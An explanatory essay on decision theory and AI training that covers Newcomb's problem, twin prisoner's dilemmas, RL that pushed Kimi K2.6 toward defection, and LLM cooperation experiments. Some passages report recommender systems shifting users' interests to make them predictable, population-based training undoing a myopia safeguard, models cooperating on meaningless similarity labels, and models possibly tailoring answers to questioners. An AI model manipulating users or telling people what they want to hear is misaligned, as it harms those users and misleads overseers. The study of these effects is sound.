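In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) propose a standard of rationality for learners that can't work out everything relevant to a decision. One of their reasons is that complete knowledge can be contradictory when the environment contains a prediction of the agent. In their Simplified Adversarial Offer, an agent chooses between a safe option that pays 1/2 and a risky option that pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this problem, chooses the safe option, and 0 otherwise. If a deterministic agent knew in advance what it would choose, it would know that the other option was worth more and would choose that one instead.

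The usual measure of regret also fails here, because a deterministic agent's regret is 1/2 in every round, whatever it does. It gets 1/2 from the safe option when the risky one "would have" given it 1, and nothing from the risky option when the safe one would have given it 1/2.

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only rewards that the agent actually receives. Their agent faces a series of decisions with rewards between 0 and 1, and before each one it estimates what it will earn. It also considers a large set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. They call the agent a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two requirements:

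- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must test it again and again by following its recommendation. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it predicts, up to its account balance. The agent follows the highest bidder, then subtracts the bid from that hypothesis's account and adds the reward received. A hypothesis that overestimates its rewards soon runs out of money. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so none is permanently excluded, but the total allowance per round shrinks towards zero.

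In Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, the hypothesis "take one box and expect $1,000,000" is correct every time it is tested. "Take both boxes and expect $1,001,000" earns only $1,000 each time, so its account runs out. "Take both boxes and expect $1,000" is also accurate, but the one-boxing hypothesis outbids it once the one-boxing hypothesis has enough in its account. The agent therefore learns to take one box. More generally, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the agent can easily identify an option that guarantees a certain reward, its average reward will eventually be at least that high. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, it learns to take the safe option and earns 1/2.

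Bell and colleagues' learners explore at random, so an exploratory act can differ from what a policy-tracking predictor predicts. An agent that chooses by a deterministic auction doesn't face this conflict between act and policy, because no random draw separates them. When it tests two-boxing, a predictor that runs the same program with the same records predicts the test and leaves the opaque box empty.

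An agent that always two-boxes has zero regret but earns little, and regret and earnings also rise together among agents that randomise. In a version of Newcomb's problem from Oesterheld and colleagues, an agent that one-boxes with probability q gets 1/4 + q/2 when it takes one box and q/4 more when it takes both. As q goes from 0 to 1, its average reward rises from 1/4 to 3/4, and its expected regret, q²/4, rises from 0 to 1/4. The agent therefore minimises regret at q = 0, where its average reward is lowest.

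Without the promises, an agent that follows the law of effect can be misled by when it tests its hypotheses. Suppose it must choose a number from a list, receives that number as its reward, and is comparing the policy of choosing the largest number with a worse policy. If it happens to test the better policy mostly on lists of small numbers, that policy will have the lower average reward. Promises remove this bias because the promise for the better policy can be small when the numbers are small, and the reward will still meet it. Choosing at random which policy to test would also remove the bias, but Oesterheld and colleagues do not want a theory of rational choice to require a source of random numbers.

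The standard doesn't fully determine how agents behave. If two agents that meet it play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, each trying to maximise only its reward in the current round, they can learn to cooperate. They can also converge on many other patterns of play, as long as each earns more than it could guarantee itself with a fixed choice. The standard applies only to the long run, so it doesn't specify how well an agent must do in its first thousand or million rounds. To meet it, an agent also needs somewhat more computing power than the hypotheses it tests. Otherwise, a hypothesis could predict the agent's choice, recommend a different one and never be tested.

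### Preparing for the worst case

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built agents that compare policies directly. A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each possible environment and maximises its average reward over all of them. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for agents that have no good basis for some of those probabilities. Where a probability is missing, the agent judges each policy by the worst environment it considers possible and chooses the policy with the best worst case.

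The agent represents each possibility as a probability distribution with a scale factor, λ, and an offset, b. If E is the expected reward under the distribution, the possibility assigns the policy a value of

λE + b.

The policy's overall value is the lowest of these values. When an observation rules out some course of events, the agent adds that course's value to b instead of discarding it. This is meant to keep its later choices consistent with the plan it would have made at the start. If the agent considers only one possibility, it behaves exactly like a Bayesian, which Aryal and colleagues confirmed in four simple environments.

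They tested the agent on Newcomb's problem with prizes of 10 and 1. The predictor reads the agent's one-boxing probability, q, and at accuracy p predicts one-boxing with probability

f(q) = (2p − 1)q + 1 − p.

With prizes in this ratio, one-boxing earns more on average when the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55, as calculated earlier. Over 1,000 rounds at each accuracy, the agent took one box when the accuracy was above 0.55 and both boxes when it was below. At an accuracy of 0.9, one-boxing earns an average of 9 per round, compared with 2 for two-boxing.

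Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so unlike Bell and colleagues' learners, it had nothing to learn. Its caution about the worst case also played no part, since it considered only one environment. Any program that calculated each policy's average payoff from the same information would have made the same choices. The test therefore supports comparing policies instead of acts, but not infra-Bayesianism in particular. Aryal and colleagues report that the agent also found the best policies, including the random mixtures, in Death in Damascus and its asymmetric version.

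Their other experiments involve worst cases but no predictor. In one, an agent chooses between two slot machines whose chances of paying out can change at any time. The first machine's chance stays between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. A Bayesian agent might choose either machine, depending on the probabilities it starts with, although one that considered all permitted values equally likely would also choose the second.

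In the experiment where the agent does learn, one machine pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In a risky world, the agent also has a small chance of losing 1,000 on the better-paying machine. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that always chose the machine with the higher expected reward. The table shows regret relative to an agent that knows which world it is in.

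| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median total regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 0.040 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 9.6 | 0.040 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 609.6 | 0.650 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0.000 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 0.4 | 0.015 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with accurate expectations when most worlds were risky, and far better than one whose expectations were badly wrong. But its median regret was about 100 times that of the accurate Bayesian when most worlds were safe. These figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds in which the agent played the worse machine in every round but one. Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on how likely the Bayesian's expectations are to be wrong and how bad a catastrophe would be.

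The program handles only small problems with a single state and few possible outcomes, and its regret still grows linearly with the number of rounds. It also has to know in advance how a predictor responds to policies. Bell and colleagues' learners start without that knowledge, and none of these experiments shows that an infra-Bayesian agent could learn this from its rewards.

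## Copies as opponents: comparing single acts or whole policies

A copy of an agent can replace the predictor in Newcomb's problem. Suppose two copies of a program must each decide, without communicating, whether to give up one point so that the other gains two. This is called the twin prisoner's dilemma. The table gives one copy's payoffs, from *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* (2026). "RL" stands for reinforcement learning.

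| | Other copy cooperates | Other copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | +1 | −1 |
| Agent defects | +2 | 0 |

Defecting earns one more point whatever the other copy does, so it is the dominant option. But if the copies always act alike, each gets 1 point by cooperating and 0 points by defecting.

We can see the correspondence with Newcomb's problem that David Lewis pointed out in 1979 by building up the payoffs in steps. Start with −1, add 2 if the other copy cooperates, and add 1 if the agent defects. The other copy's cooperation corresponds to a full opaque box with M = 2, and defecting corresponds to taking a small prize of K = 1 as well. The agent's act has no effect on the other copy's act, but both depend on the same program. With these prizes, the accuracy threshold from Newcomb's problem is

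1/2 + K/(2M) = 0.75.

Cooperators therefore earn more on average if the copies' acts match more than three quarters of the time. The correspondence with Newcomb's problem is exact only when defecting gains the same amount whatever the other player does. With the payoffs in Axelrod's tournament, defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, as if the small prize in Newcomb's problem depended on what was in the opaque box.

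If both copies compute their random numbers from the same seed, their acts match even when their policy randomises. If they draw independently, the other copy is like a predictor that tracks only the policy. It cooperates with the same probability as the agent, x, so the policy averages

−1 + 2x + (1 − x) = x.

### Random pairing and the fate of dominated strategies

Agents usually play against others besides their own copies. Suppose that a share x of a large population always cooperates, the rest always defect, and agents meet at random. Cooperators then get an average payoff of 2x − 1, and defectors get 2x.

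In the continuous form of the replicator equation, each type's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average. Cooperators earn 1 less than defectors at every mix, so the ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time. A population with 99% cooperators becomes 99% defectors after about 9.2 units.

The replicator dynamics eliminate every strictly dominated type for the same reason. If one type earns more than another at every mix, the ratio of the first to the second keeps rising. The argument also works for other imitation rules, as long as types with higher payoffs always have higher percentage growth rates. Economists hoped that results like this would give evolutionary support to ideas about rationality. According to Viossat (2011), perhaps the most basic of these is that agents should not play strictly dominated strategies.

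That support is fragile. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, proved that strictly dominated strategies survive in some games under any rule of change that meets four mild conditions:

- Small changes in payoffs or shares cause only small changes in growth.
- Away from equilibrium, strategies with higher payoffs tend to grow faster.
- The population never comes to rest while some agent could gain by switching.
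- If the best available strategy is one that nobody uses, some agents start to use it.

Pure copying fails the last condition, because nobody can copy a strategy that is absent.

In one of Hofbauer and Sandholm's examples, agents play rock-paper-scissors, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth −2. Under many rules for switching moves, the population cycles among the three moves forever. Hofbauer and Sandholm add a fourth move that works like scissors but always earns slightly less. When scissors does well, so does the fourth move, and agents who are losing with other moves switch to either one. If agents switch to any move that is currently earning more than their own, at least 10% of the population repeatedly plays the inferior move even when it earns 0.31 less than scissors, and at least 1% does so when it earns 0.66 less. In a similar game, the inferior move survives even if agents mostly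 imitate one another and only occasionally switch directly to a better move. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* attributes such results to the advantage that these rules give to rare strategies.

Dominated strategies survive in these examples only because the population never stabilizes, so a mediocre strategy sometimes does well. This does not help cooperators in the twin prisoner's dilemma, because in a population of only cooperators and defectors, defectors always earn more and no cycle starts.

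### Pairing like with like

Cooperation can spread if agents meet their own type more often than chance would allow. Suppose each agent meets its own type with probability r and a random member of the population otherwise. Cooperators then average

r + (1 − r)(2x − 1)

and defectors average

(1 − r)2x.

The difference is r − (1 − r), or 2r − 1, so cooperators earn more whenever r is above one half, however common they are. At r = 0.75, they grow from 1% of the population to 99% in about 18 units of time.

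For an agent that pays c to give its partner b, the same calculation gives a difference of rb − c. Cooperation therefore spreads when

rb > c.

This is Hamilton's rule, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964 to explain why animals help their relatives. In his case, r measures how much more likely a relative is than a random member of the population to carry the gene for helping. For full siblings r is one half, so giving up one point to give a sibling two breaks even.

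The condition for one-boxers to spread has the same form. When a predictor's accuracy is p, the one-boxer's chance of a full box is higher than the two-boxer's by 2p − 1. With 2p − 1 for r, M for b and K for c, Hamilton's rule becomes (2p − 1)M > K, which rearranges to the usual accuracy threshold.

Skyrms (1994) argued in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* that the correct framework for evolution with correlated pairing is the one in Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, a standard statement of EDT. Under correlated pairing, a type's average payoff is the sum of its payoffs against each possible opponent, weighted by the probability of meeting that opponent given the agent's own type. This is EDT's formula with the agent's type in place of its act. When pairing is random, the probabilities are the same for every type, so the dominant option wins.

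An agent can meet its copies often and still have an r of zero. If one program runs 95% of the agents in a market, random pairing matches it with itself 95% of the time. But a rare variant that defects meets the same mix of opponents, so it earns more. Cooperation needs something that gives the variant different opponents, such as an owner who has its agents deal mainly with each other. Recognition can have the same effect, as the signals about opponents' types did in Topper's simulations.

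### What counts as a type

Hamilton's rule doesn't specify whether selection compares single acts or whole policies. If each policy plays only against its own copies, and each copy randomises independently, a policy that cooperates with probability x earns x on average. Selection among whole policies therefore favours those that cooperate more, until all of them always cooperate.

Random choice does better if defecting against a cooperator pays more. Let T be the payoff for doing so, with the other three payoffs unchanged. The policy then averages

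x² + (T − 1)x(1 − x).

When T is above 3, a random policy has the highest average payoff. At T = 4, the best policy cooperates 75% of the time and averages 1.125, compared with 1 for constant cooperation. At T = 10, the best policy cooperates about 56% of the time and averages 2.53, and a fair coin is almost as good at 2.5. The copies gain because one sometimes collects the 10 while the other loses only 1, which requires them to use independent random numbers.

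Training often compares single acts instead. Suppose a trainer runs one policy 16 times on the same prompt and scores each sample by its average payoff against the other 15. With T = 2 and 12 cooperators in the group, each cooperator faces 11 cooperators and 4 defectors and scores

(11 − 4)/15 ≈ 0.47.

Each defector faces 12 cooperators and 3 defectors and scores

(12 × 2)/15 = 1.6.

The group's average is 0.75. Group relative policy optimisation, a common method for training language models, makes samples more likely if they score above their group's average and less likely if they score below it. Defectors score above the average here, so the method reinforces defection. The next group will probably contain fewer cooperators and have a lower average, and defectors will again score above it. This continues until the policy almost always defects and earns almost nothing.

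All 16 samples come from the same policy, so cooperators and defectors face the same group of opponents, except that a sample doesn't play itself. A cooperator therefore has one fewer cooperator to play than a defector does. This makes defectors score 17/15 more than cooperators, instead of exactly 1 more, whatever the mix of the two.

Pooling samples from different policies can reverse the result. Suppose half of the samples come from a policy that cooperates 90% of the time and half from one that cooperates 10% of the time, and each sample plays only samples from its own policy. Nine tenths of the cooperating samples come from the more cooperative policy, so they tend to have cooperative opponents. Cooperating samples earn an average of 0.64 and defecting ones 0.36. Here r is the share of the variation in acts that differences between policies explain, and cooperating samples earn more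 when it is above one half. In this example it is 0.64. If the policies' values of x are spread evenly from 0 to 1, r is only one third. Defecting samples then earn more on average, although the policies that cooperate more still earn more.

An agent that follows EDT faces the same calculation when it is unsure how likely it is to cooperate. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* derives the rule. If the agent is certain that it always cooperates or always defects, but not which, its act reveals its copy's act and EDT recommends cooperation. If it knows its exact probability of cooperating, EDT recommends defection, just as it recommends two-boxing to an agent that knows its own q. If it considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, EDT still recommends defection, because r is only one third.

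### Training Kimi K2.6 against itself

Bell and colleagues' theorem already suggested that learners that compare acts would come to defect against their copies. Researchers used Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot AI, to test whether such training would also change which decision theory a model endorses.

They wrote 32 prompts, each describing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against another instance of the same model. In one, two market stalls each decide whether to hold the standard price or cut it. In another, each instance writes a haiku, and the score depends only on which haikus mention a river. The prompts avoid words such as "prisoner", "defect" and "Newcomb", but the model still reliably recognised the game. In half of the prompts, defecting against a cooperator scores 10 instead of 2, so the best policy for a group of copies is to choose at random.

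At each training step, the model answered every prompt 16 times, and the researchers scored each answer against the other 15 as described above. Pairing the answers off instead would have made the scores depend more on luck. In a group of two cooperators and two defectors, for example, the cooperators would score higher than the defectors if they happened to be paired with each other.

If every answer in a group is the same, the group has no effect on training, because every score equals the average. When the model cooperates on a prompt 99% of the time, about 85% of its groups of 16 will be unanimous, so the model changes slowly at first. The researchers chose prompts on which the model's initial rates of cooperation varied.

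Training converged after 70 steps. In the sample answers to the market-stall prompt from steps 1 and 35, the model identified slashing the price as the dominant option, but it held its price because it concluded that an identical instance would make the same choice. In the sample answer from step 70, it slashed its price because that was the dominant option.

The model's stated opinions also changed. Across 1,000 samples, it named CDT as the correct decision theory 3.4 times as often as before training. On 130 attitude questions from DTBench, a decision theory benchmark, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. The net shift was about 32% of the answers that had agreed only with EDT. Only 3 of the 24 concerned prisoner's dilemmas against copies, while 7 involved a predictor and 8 involved several parties, so the change extended beyond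 the kind of problem in the prompts.

One explanation is that training reinforces whole answers, including the reasoning that leads to the choice. If answers that reason from dominance score higher, that style of reasoning becomes more common along with defection. A commenter on the post suggested that the model may associate CDT with acts that people call defection. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

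Another commenter objected that a training method has failed if it lowers the average reward, and compared the effect to brain damage. Others pointed out that reinforcement learning normally improves a policy against fixed opponents. The new policy does improve in that sense, since constant defection earns 1.5 against a copy that still cooperates 75% of the time, compared with 0.75 for the old policy. The average falls because the copies change too. Subtracting the group's average from each score does not cause the drop, since defectors also have higher raw scores.

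Rewarding each answer with the pair's combined payoff would favor cooperation instead. In the table, the combined payoff is 2 for two cooperators, 1 for a cooperator and a defector, and 0 for two defectors, so cooperating always adds one point to the total. One participant in the discussion thought AI companies probably already reward teams of agents this way.

The researchers claim only to have shown that the effect is possible. They designed a very simple environment to make it as easy as possible to observe. They think companies are very unlikely to train real products on prompts that so closely resemble the twin prisoner's dilemma. In more general multi-agent training, the pressure towards CDT might be much weaker and noisier, although the amount of training could be far larger. They have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in practice, and other training aimed at a model's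 decision-making might easily override it.

They also suggest a possible defence. Before acting, the model could work out which policy it would want all its instances to follow, and then follow it. With the payoffs in the table, it would always cooperate, so training would have no defecting answers to reinforce. But if the payoff for defecting against a cooperator were 4, the best policy would be to cooperate 75% of the time. A model that cannot reliably randomise in its own reasoning would produce some answers that defect for other reasons, and training would reinforce those until it always defected.

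The researchers' remedy is to give the model an outside source of random numbers. If the model always follows the draw, training cannot make defection more common, because it can't change how often the draw selects defection. The copies can then keep their average of 1.125. Outside randomness can therefore protect a good policy from a training method that compares single acts, even though nobody is trying to predict the model.

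### Selecting among whole learners

An earlier experiment shows how selection among whole learners can produce cooperation even when each learner on its own learns to defect. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had agents play a prisoner's dilemma against their own past. Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by half a point at the current step and raises it by one point at the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5.

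Cooperating now causes the later gain, as in repeated play of Newcomb's problem, so a CDT agent that cares about future rewards would cooperate. But Krueger and colleagues used learners that aim only at the reward for the current step, so defecting is the better act for them.

The researchers wanted the learners to defect. They worried about systems such as news recommenders, which are meant to predict what users will click but could also become more accurate by making users more predictable. Changing users improves accuracy only later, so training a system to maximize only its immediate reward seems to remove the incentive to change them. Cooperation in the dilemma would show that this safeguard had failed.

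Learners trained in the ordinary way almost never cooperated. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best-performing 20%, including everything they have learned. In large populations, the learners then often cooperated, especially when the intervals were short. The rewards and each learner's own learning method did not change.

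Part of the explanation is that when the interval covers several steps, selection can favour a learner for the delayed benefits of its earlier acts. But learners also cooperated when the interval was a single step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated at the previous step, and so starts with an extra point. Selection then favours cooperators because their present policy correlates with their past acts.

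Two further experiments support this account. When Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a method that adjusts learners based on their total reward over an interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step. They also tested a single learner that kept an estimate of the reward for each act and tried a random act 10% of the time. In three of five runs, it cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. Its estimates mixed rewards from different periods, much like those of the ε-greedy learner that kept returning to one-boxing.

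To remove the effect, Krueger and colleagues moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so the benefit of its cooperation went to whichever learner came after it. Cooperation fell almost to its level under ordinary training, although it still reached 20% in groups of ten learners with one-step intervals. In terms of Hamilton's rule, moving the learners lowers r, because each learner meets the past acts of others instead of its own and so is no longer always paired with its own type.

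The remedy did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender. Population-based training made predictions more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and further. The simulation assumed that recommendations affect users, so it shows that selection can strengthen such an effect but not that real recommenders have it.

### What language models choose in these games

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested how nine language models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. When told nothing about the other player, all except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The researchers then told the models how similar the other player was to them, from 0% to 100%, and collected ten answers at each level.

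Six models, including Kimi K2.6, always defected at a stated similarity of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level and tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker, as CDT does. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of its answers at 80% similarity but never cooperated at higher similarities. GPT-4o switched between cooperating and defecting throughout.

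The models' written reasoning suggests that those that cooperated did so mainly for their own benefit. Kundu and colleagues used another language model to label the arguments in this reasoning. Maximising one's own payoff was an important consideration at every level of stated similarity, while concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent. As the stated similarity rose, the models more often argued that players who reason alike will choose alike, an argument that appeared in up to 96% of answers.

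Kundu and colleagues formalized this reasoning. Suppose both players follow the same strategy and one considers changing it. That player assumes that the other will make the same change with probability b and will otherwise keep the original strategy. The original strategy is a similarity equilibrium if, on this assumption, no change would raise the player's expected payoff. This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium when b is 0, and the player chooses as if for both when b is 1.

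With the payoffs in the table, a player that leaves mutual cooperation to defect expects

b × 0 + (1 − b) × 2 = 2(1 − b),

which is less than the 1 it already gets if b is above one half. A player that leaves mutual defection to cooperate expects 2b − 1, which is more than 0 under the same condition. Above one half, only cooperation is stable. Kundu and colleagues find the same threshold for the prisoner's dilemma in their experiments, and it is the value of r at which cooperation begins to spread under paired copying. They present the model as a description of behaviour and do not try to settle whether it is rational, since a causal decision theorist would defect at any value of b.

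Most of the models, however, did not check whether a similarity score was good evidence about the other player's choice. In another experiment, Kundu and colleagues named the test that had supposedly produced the score, and some of these tests were only coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised that these scores were meaningless, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when a meaningless score reached 100%. Three other models often cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. A defector could easily exploit a program that cooperates for such reasons, since a convincing label would be enough.

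The effect of scores based on the models' real answers depended on the test. When the researchers measured similarity by agreement on moral questions or personality tests, the models mostly cooperated and obtained about 72% of the possible benefit. When the researchers used a difficult academic exam instead, the models disagreed so often that they nearly always defected.

### What language models say about decision theory

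Language models mostly say they favour one-boxing. In an informal test early in 2026, seven leading models all said they would take one box in Newcomb's problem. When the tester reduced the large prize to $1,001, DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes, which earns more on average unless the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini kept to one box, while Qwen declined to give a personal answer when asked again. The test collected very few answers per model, and the wording and confidence of the answers varied when the tester repeated questions.

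*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT as their preferred theory in all 100 answers. Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which Kundu and colleagues cite, found that more capable models viewed EDT more favourably.

These answers are weak evidence of how the models would act. The models were trained on much human writing about Newcomb's problem and can repeat its conclusions without applying them elsewhere. One commenter on the Kimi experiment suspected that they also tailor their answers to the questioner, since people who ask about FDT tend to like it. The choices in the similarity experiments come closer to showing how models act, but the points at stake existed only in a prompt.

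Training that compares single acts may push models towards CDT, yet the most capable models profess the opposite. One of DTBench's developers thinks this is probably because AI companies do not yet do much of the relevant multi-agent training. Another possible explanation is that training changes what models do without changing what they say. In the Kimi experiment, the model's choices and its stated views both changed, but not equally. After training, it said in 18 of 20 answers that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma was irrational, compared with none before. But when the researchers asked whether LessWrong, where most users favour cooperating, recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, it still answered no all 20 times.

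## Whether success under selection shows that a choice is rational

Both sides of the dispute over Newcomb's problem agree that one-boxers end up richer when the predictor is good, and so leave more copies when copying follows payoff. One-boxers have long put this to two-boxers as a taunt: "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" As an argument, it has two premises:

- Agents that take one box reliably end up richer than agents that take both.
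- A rational choice is one that serves the agent's ends, and here the agent's only end is money.

The conclusion is that one-boxing is rational.

The second premise can mean two things. A choice might serve an agent's ends because it leaves the agent with more money than the other option would have, or because agents who make that choice have more money than agents who don't. In most decisions the same choice meets both standards, but in Newcomb's problem two-boxing meets the first and one-boxing meets the second.

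### The causalist answer

Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, replies that two-boxers never had any choice about the million. Their opaque boxes were already empty when they chose, so they got the most they could, which was $1,000. Lewis says that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, because the money is in place before the choice and is not caused by it.

*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) quotes a similar answer from James Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). Joyce imagines a psychologist who offers people $1,000 in cash, having already paid $1,000,000 into the bank accounts of those he expected to refuse. Rachel accepts the cash and Irene refuses it. Rachel admits she wishes she were more like Irene, since the psychologist would then have made her rich. But she is wishing for Irene's options, and still thinks anyone should take the $1,000, whatever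 type they are.

On this view, a fair comparison is between agents who face the same boxes. Suppose 500 agents take one box, 500 take both, and the predictor is right about 90% of each group.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 450 agents get $1,000,000 | 50 agents get $0 | $900,000 |
| Two-boxers | 50 agents get $1,001,000 | 450 agents get $1,000 | $101,000 |

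Two-boxers get $1,000 more in each of the first two columns. Causalists judge the choice by those columns, but the last column determines which choice spreads when agents copy others according to payoff.

Yudkowsky's blog post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* objects that Rachel's envy of Irene is strange. Envying someone's genes makes sense because you can't choose your own, but Rachel envies only a choice she could make herself. A causalist can answer that Rachel envies Irene for what the psychologist predicted on Friday. Refusing the cash on Monday would not change the prediction about Rachel.

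The taunt also counts against evidentialists, who usually make it. Gibbard and Harper described a version in which people see what is in the opaque box before deciding whether to take the $1,000. Out of a million people, 10,000 find the large prize, and only 100 of those also take the $1,000. People disposed to leave the $1,000 tend to become millionaires, but an agent following EDT takes it, because it can already see the million. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer called Chloe uses a transparent-box game in the same way against a one-boxer called Erica. Gibbard and Harper thought it absurd to leave the $1,000 in their version and concluded that the argument from success must be flawed. Yudkowsky instead accepts the argument whether or not the contents are visible, and would leave the $1,000.

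Lewis did not think his answer refuted the one-boxers. He asked whether everyone could at least agree that a predictor can make rational people poor, whichever theory of rationality is correct. To test this, he imagined a predictor that everyone knows to be accurate and that fills the opaque box only if it expects the choice EDT calls irrational. As before, let g be the agent's probability of a full box given one-boxing minus its probability given two-boxing. EDT recommends one box when g is above 0.001.

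- If g is above 0.001, two-boxing is irrational, so the predictor fills the box for two-boxers. But then g is close to −1.
- If g is below 0.001, one-boxing is irrational, so the predictor fills the box for one-boxers. But then g is close to 1.
- If g is exactly 0.001, neither choice is irrational, so the predictor never fills the box. But then g is 0.

Under EDT, an announcement that a choice will bring riches makes that choice rational, so a case in which a predictor announces that it will reward an irrational choice contradicts itself. A one-boxer can therefore consistently deny that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, while a two-boxer can consistently assert it. Lewis called this a standoff, and Bales defends the same verdict in *Richness and rationality*.

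### Greene's experiments on decision theories

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, argues that the two sides are running different experiments. He compares decision theorists to pharmaceutical scientists, who give patients different treatments and measure the effects. A causalist treats the act as the treatment and holds fixed everything the act cannot cause, including the contents of the opaque box. Agents who take both boxes then get $1,000 more than they would have by taking one. Greene proposes making the agent's decision theory the treatment instead. The theory can influence the prediction, so this experiment does not hold the prediction fixed.

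These are thought experiments, with three steps:

1. Describe the agent's beliefs about its situation, including the probabilities and what it thinks depends on what.
2. Imagine a situation in which those beliefs are accurate.
3. Work out the average results for agents that follow different theories.

The second step is necessary because we cannot infer payoffs from someone's beliefs alone. Nozick originally said only that the chooser has enormous confidence in the predictor. One-boxers will tend to be rich only if that confidence is justified.

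An experimenter could do something close to this with software. She could install one of several decision theories in each of 1,000 otherwise identical programs, let a predictor examine them, and then offer each one the boxes. If the predictor is good, the programs with a one-boxing theory would earn more on average.

Greene's test can count against the choice made by people who are better off. In the smoking lesion problem, people who refrain from smoking are healthier on average, but only because fewer of them have the lesion. Installing a different theory in someone would not change whether they have the lesion, so theories that recommend smoking do better on the test. EDT, at least in its usual form, therefore fails the test in this problem, although it passes in the original Newcomb's problem.

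Ordinary selection can favor the wrong choice in this case. Suppose half of a population has the lesion, only those people smoke, and children inherit both the lesion and the habit. If 99% of those with the lesion die of cancer before having children and 1% of the others do, refraining from smoking will spread quickly, although it protects nobody. Likewise, a company that copies its most profitable programs may spread a useless habit because it happens to occur in programs with some other advantage. To find out what the habit does, the company would have to assign it to programs independently of their other features.

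Greene's main reason for testing theories is that rationality should not be a handicap. Weak abilities, false beliefs and bad luck can all stop people from reaching their goals, and he finds it odd to add rationality to the list. If agents have the same abilities, beliefs and luck, those that tend to do best should be the most rational.

He also appeals to Thomas Schelling's work on coordination. Two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if they name the same side. Under standard game theory, they have no reason to prefer either side, so they should choose at random, which succeeds half the time. But a large majority of people say heads. If 80% do, two strangers match 68% of the time. Schelling concluded that the best rule anyone can find is a rational rule, whatever its justification.

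A causalist can accept all these results and still say that rationality concerns acts. Greene admits that the experiments do not force anyone to treat the problem differently. He thinks that people who judge by acts should accept that rational agents sometimes end up worse off, without blaming the predictor. He points out that the predictor rewards agents it expects to one-box, and would do so whether or not one-boxing was irrational.

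Greene's proposal also has a limit that matters when agents are copied. If a prediction is made before an agent exists, the agent's own theory cannot influence it, so Greene says that such cases test whatever produced the agent, not the agent's rationality. For example, a client might read a program's code once and then open large accounts for all its future copies. Their success would reflect well on the company that wrote the code, but under Greene's rule it would not show whether the copies choose rationally.

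It is also hard to write down a theory that does well in all such experiments. Edward McClennen proposed that agents should stick to plans they resolved on earlier, but an agent that first hears of the predictor when it sees the boxes has made no such plan. Christopher Meacham proposed that agents should follow the strategy they would have chosen before they had any evidence. Greene notes that such an agent would not know whether the prediction had already happened. Let t be its probability that it had not. On a causal reading of the proposal, and with a nearly perfect predictor, a one-boxing strategy gains M − K if the prediction is still to come and loses K if it is not, so it is better when

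t(M − K) > (1 − t)K,

or t > K/M, which is 0.001. Greene sees no clear way to settle what t should be. He thinks that functional decision theory might avoid the problem, because it does not depend on where the agent is in time.

### Two professors and their electric shocks

*Newcomb University* (Elga 2020) presents the dispute as a short play. Professor Causey, a causalist, shows a visitor called Neutra around a building with unusual electrical outlets. Each outlet scans the brain of anyone who approaches and predicts whether they will touch it. If it predicts a touch, it shocks them whether or not they touch it, but the shock is slightly worse if they don't. If it predicts no touch, it doesn't shock them, and it plays a pleasant melody if they touch it. Touching is therefore the dominant option. Causey touches every outlet he passes and always gets a shock, and nobody has ever heard the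 melody. First-year students don't touch the outlets, and any cat that touches one learns not to do it again.

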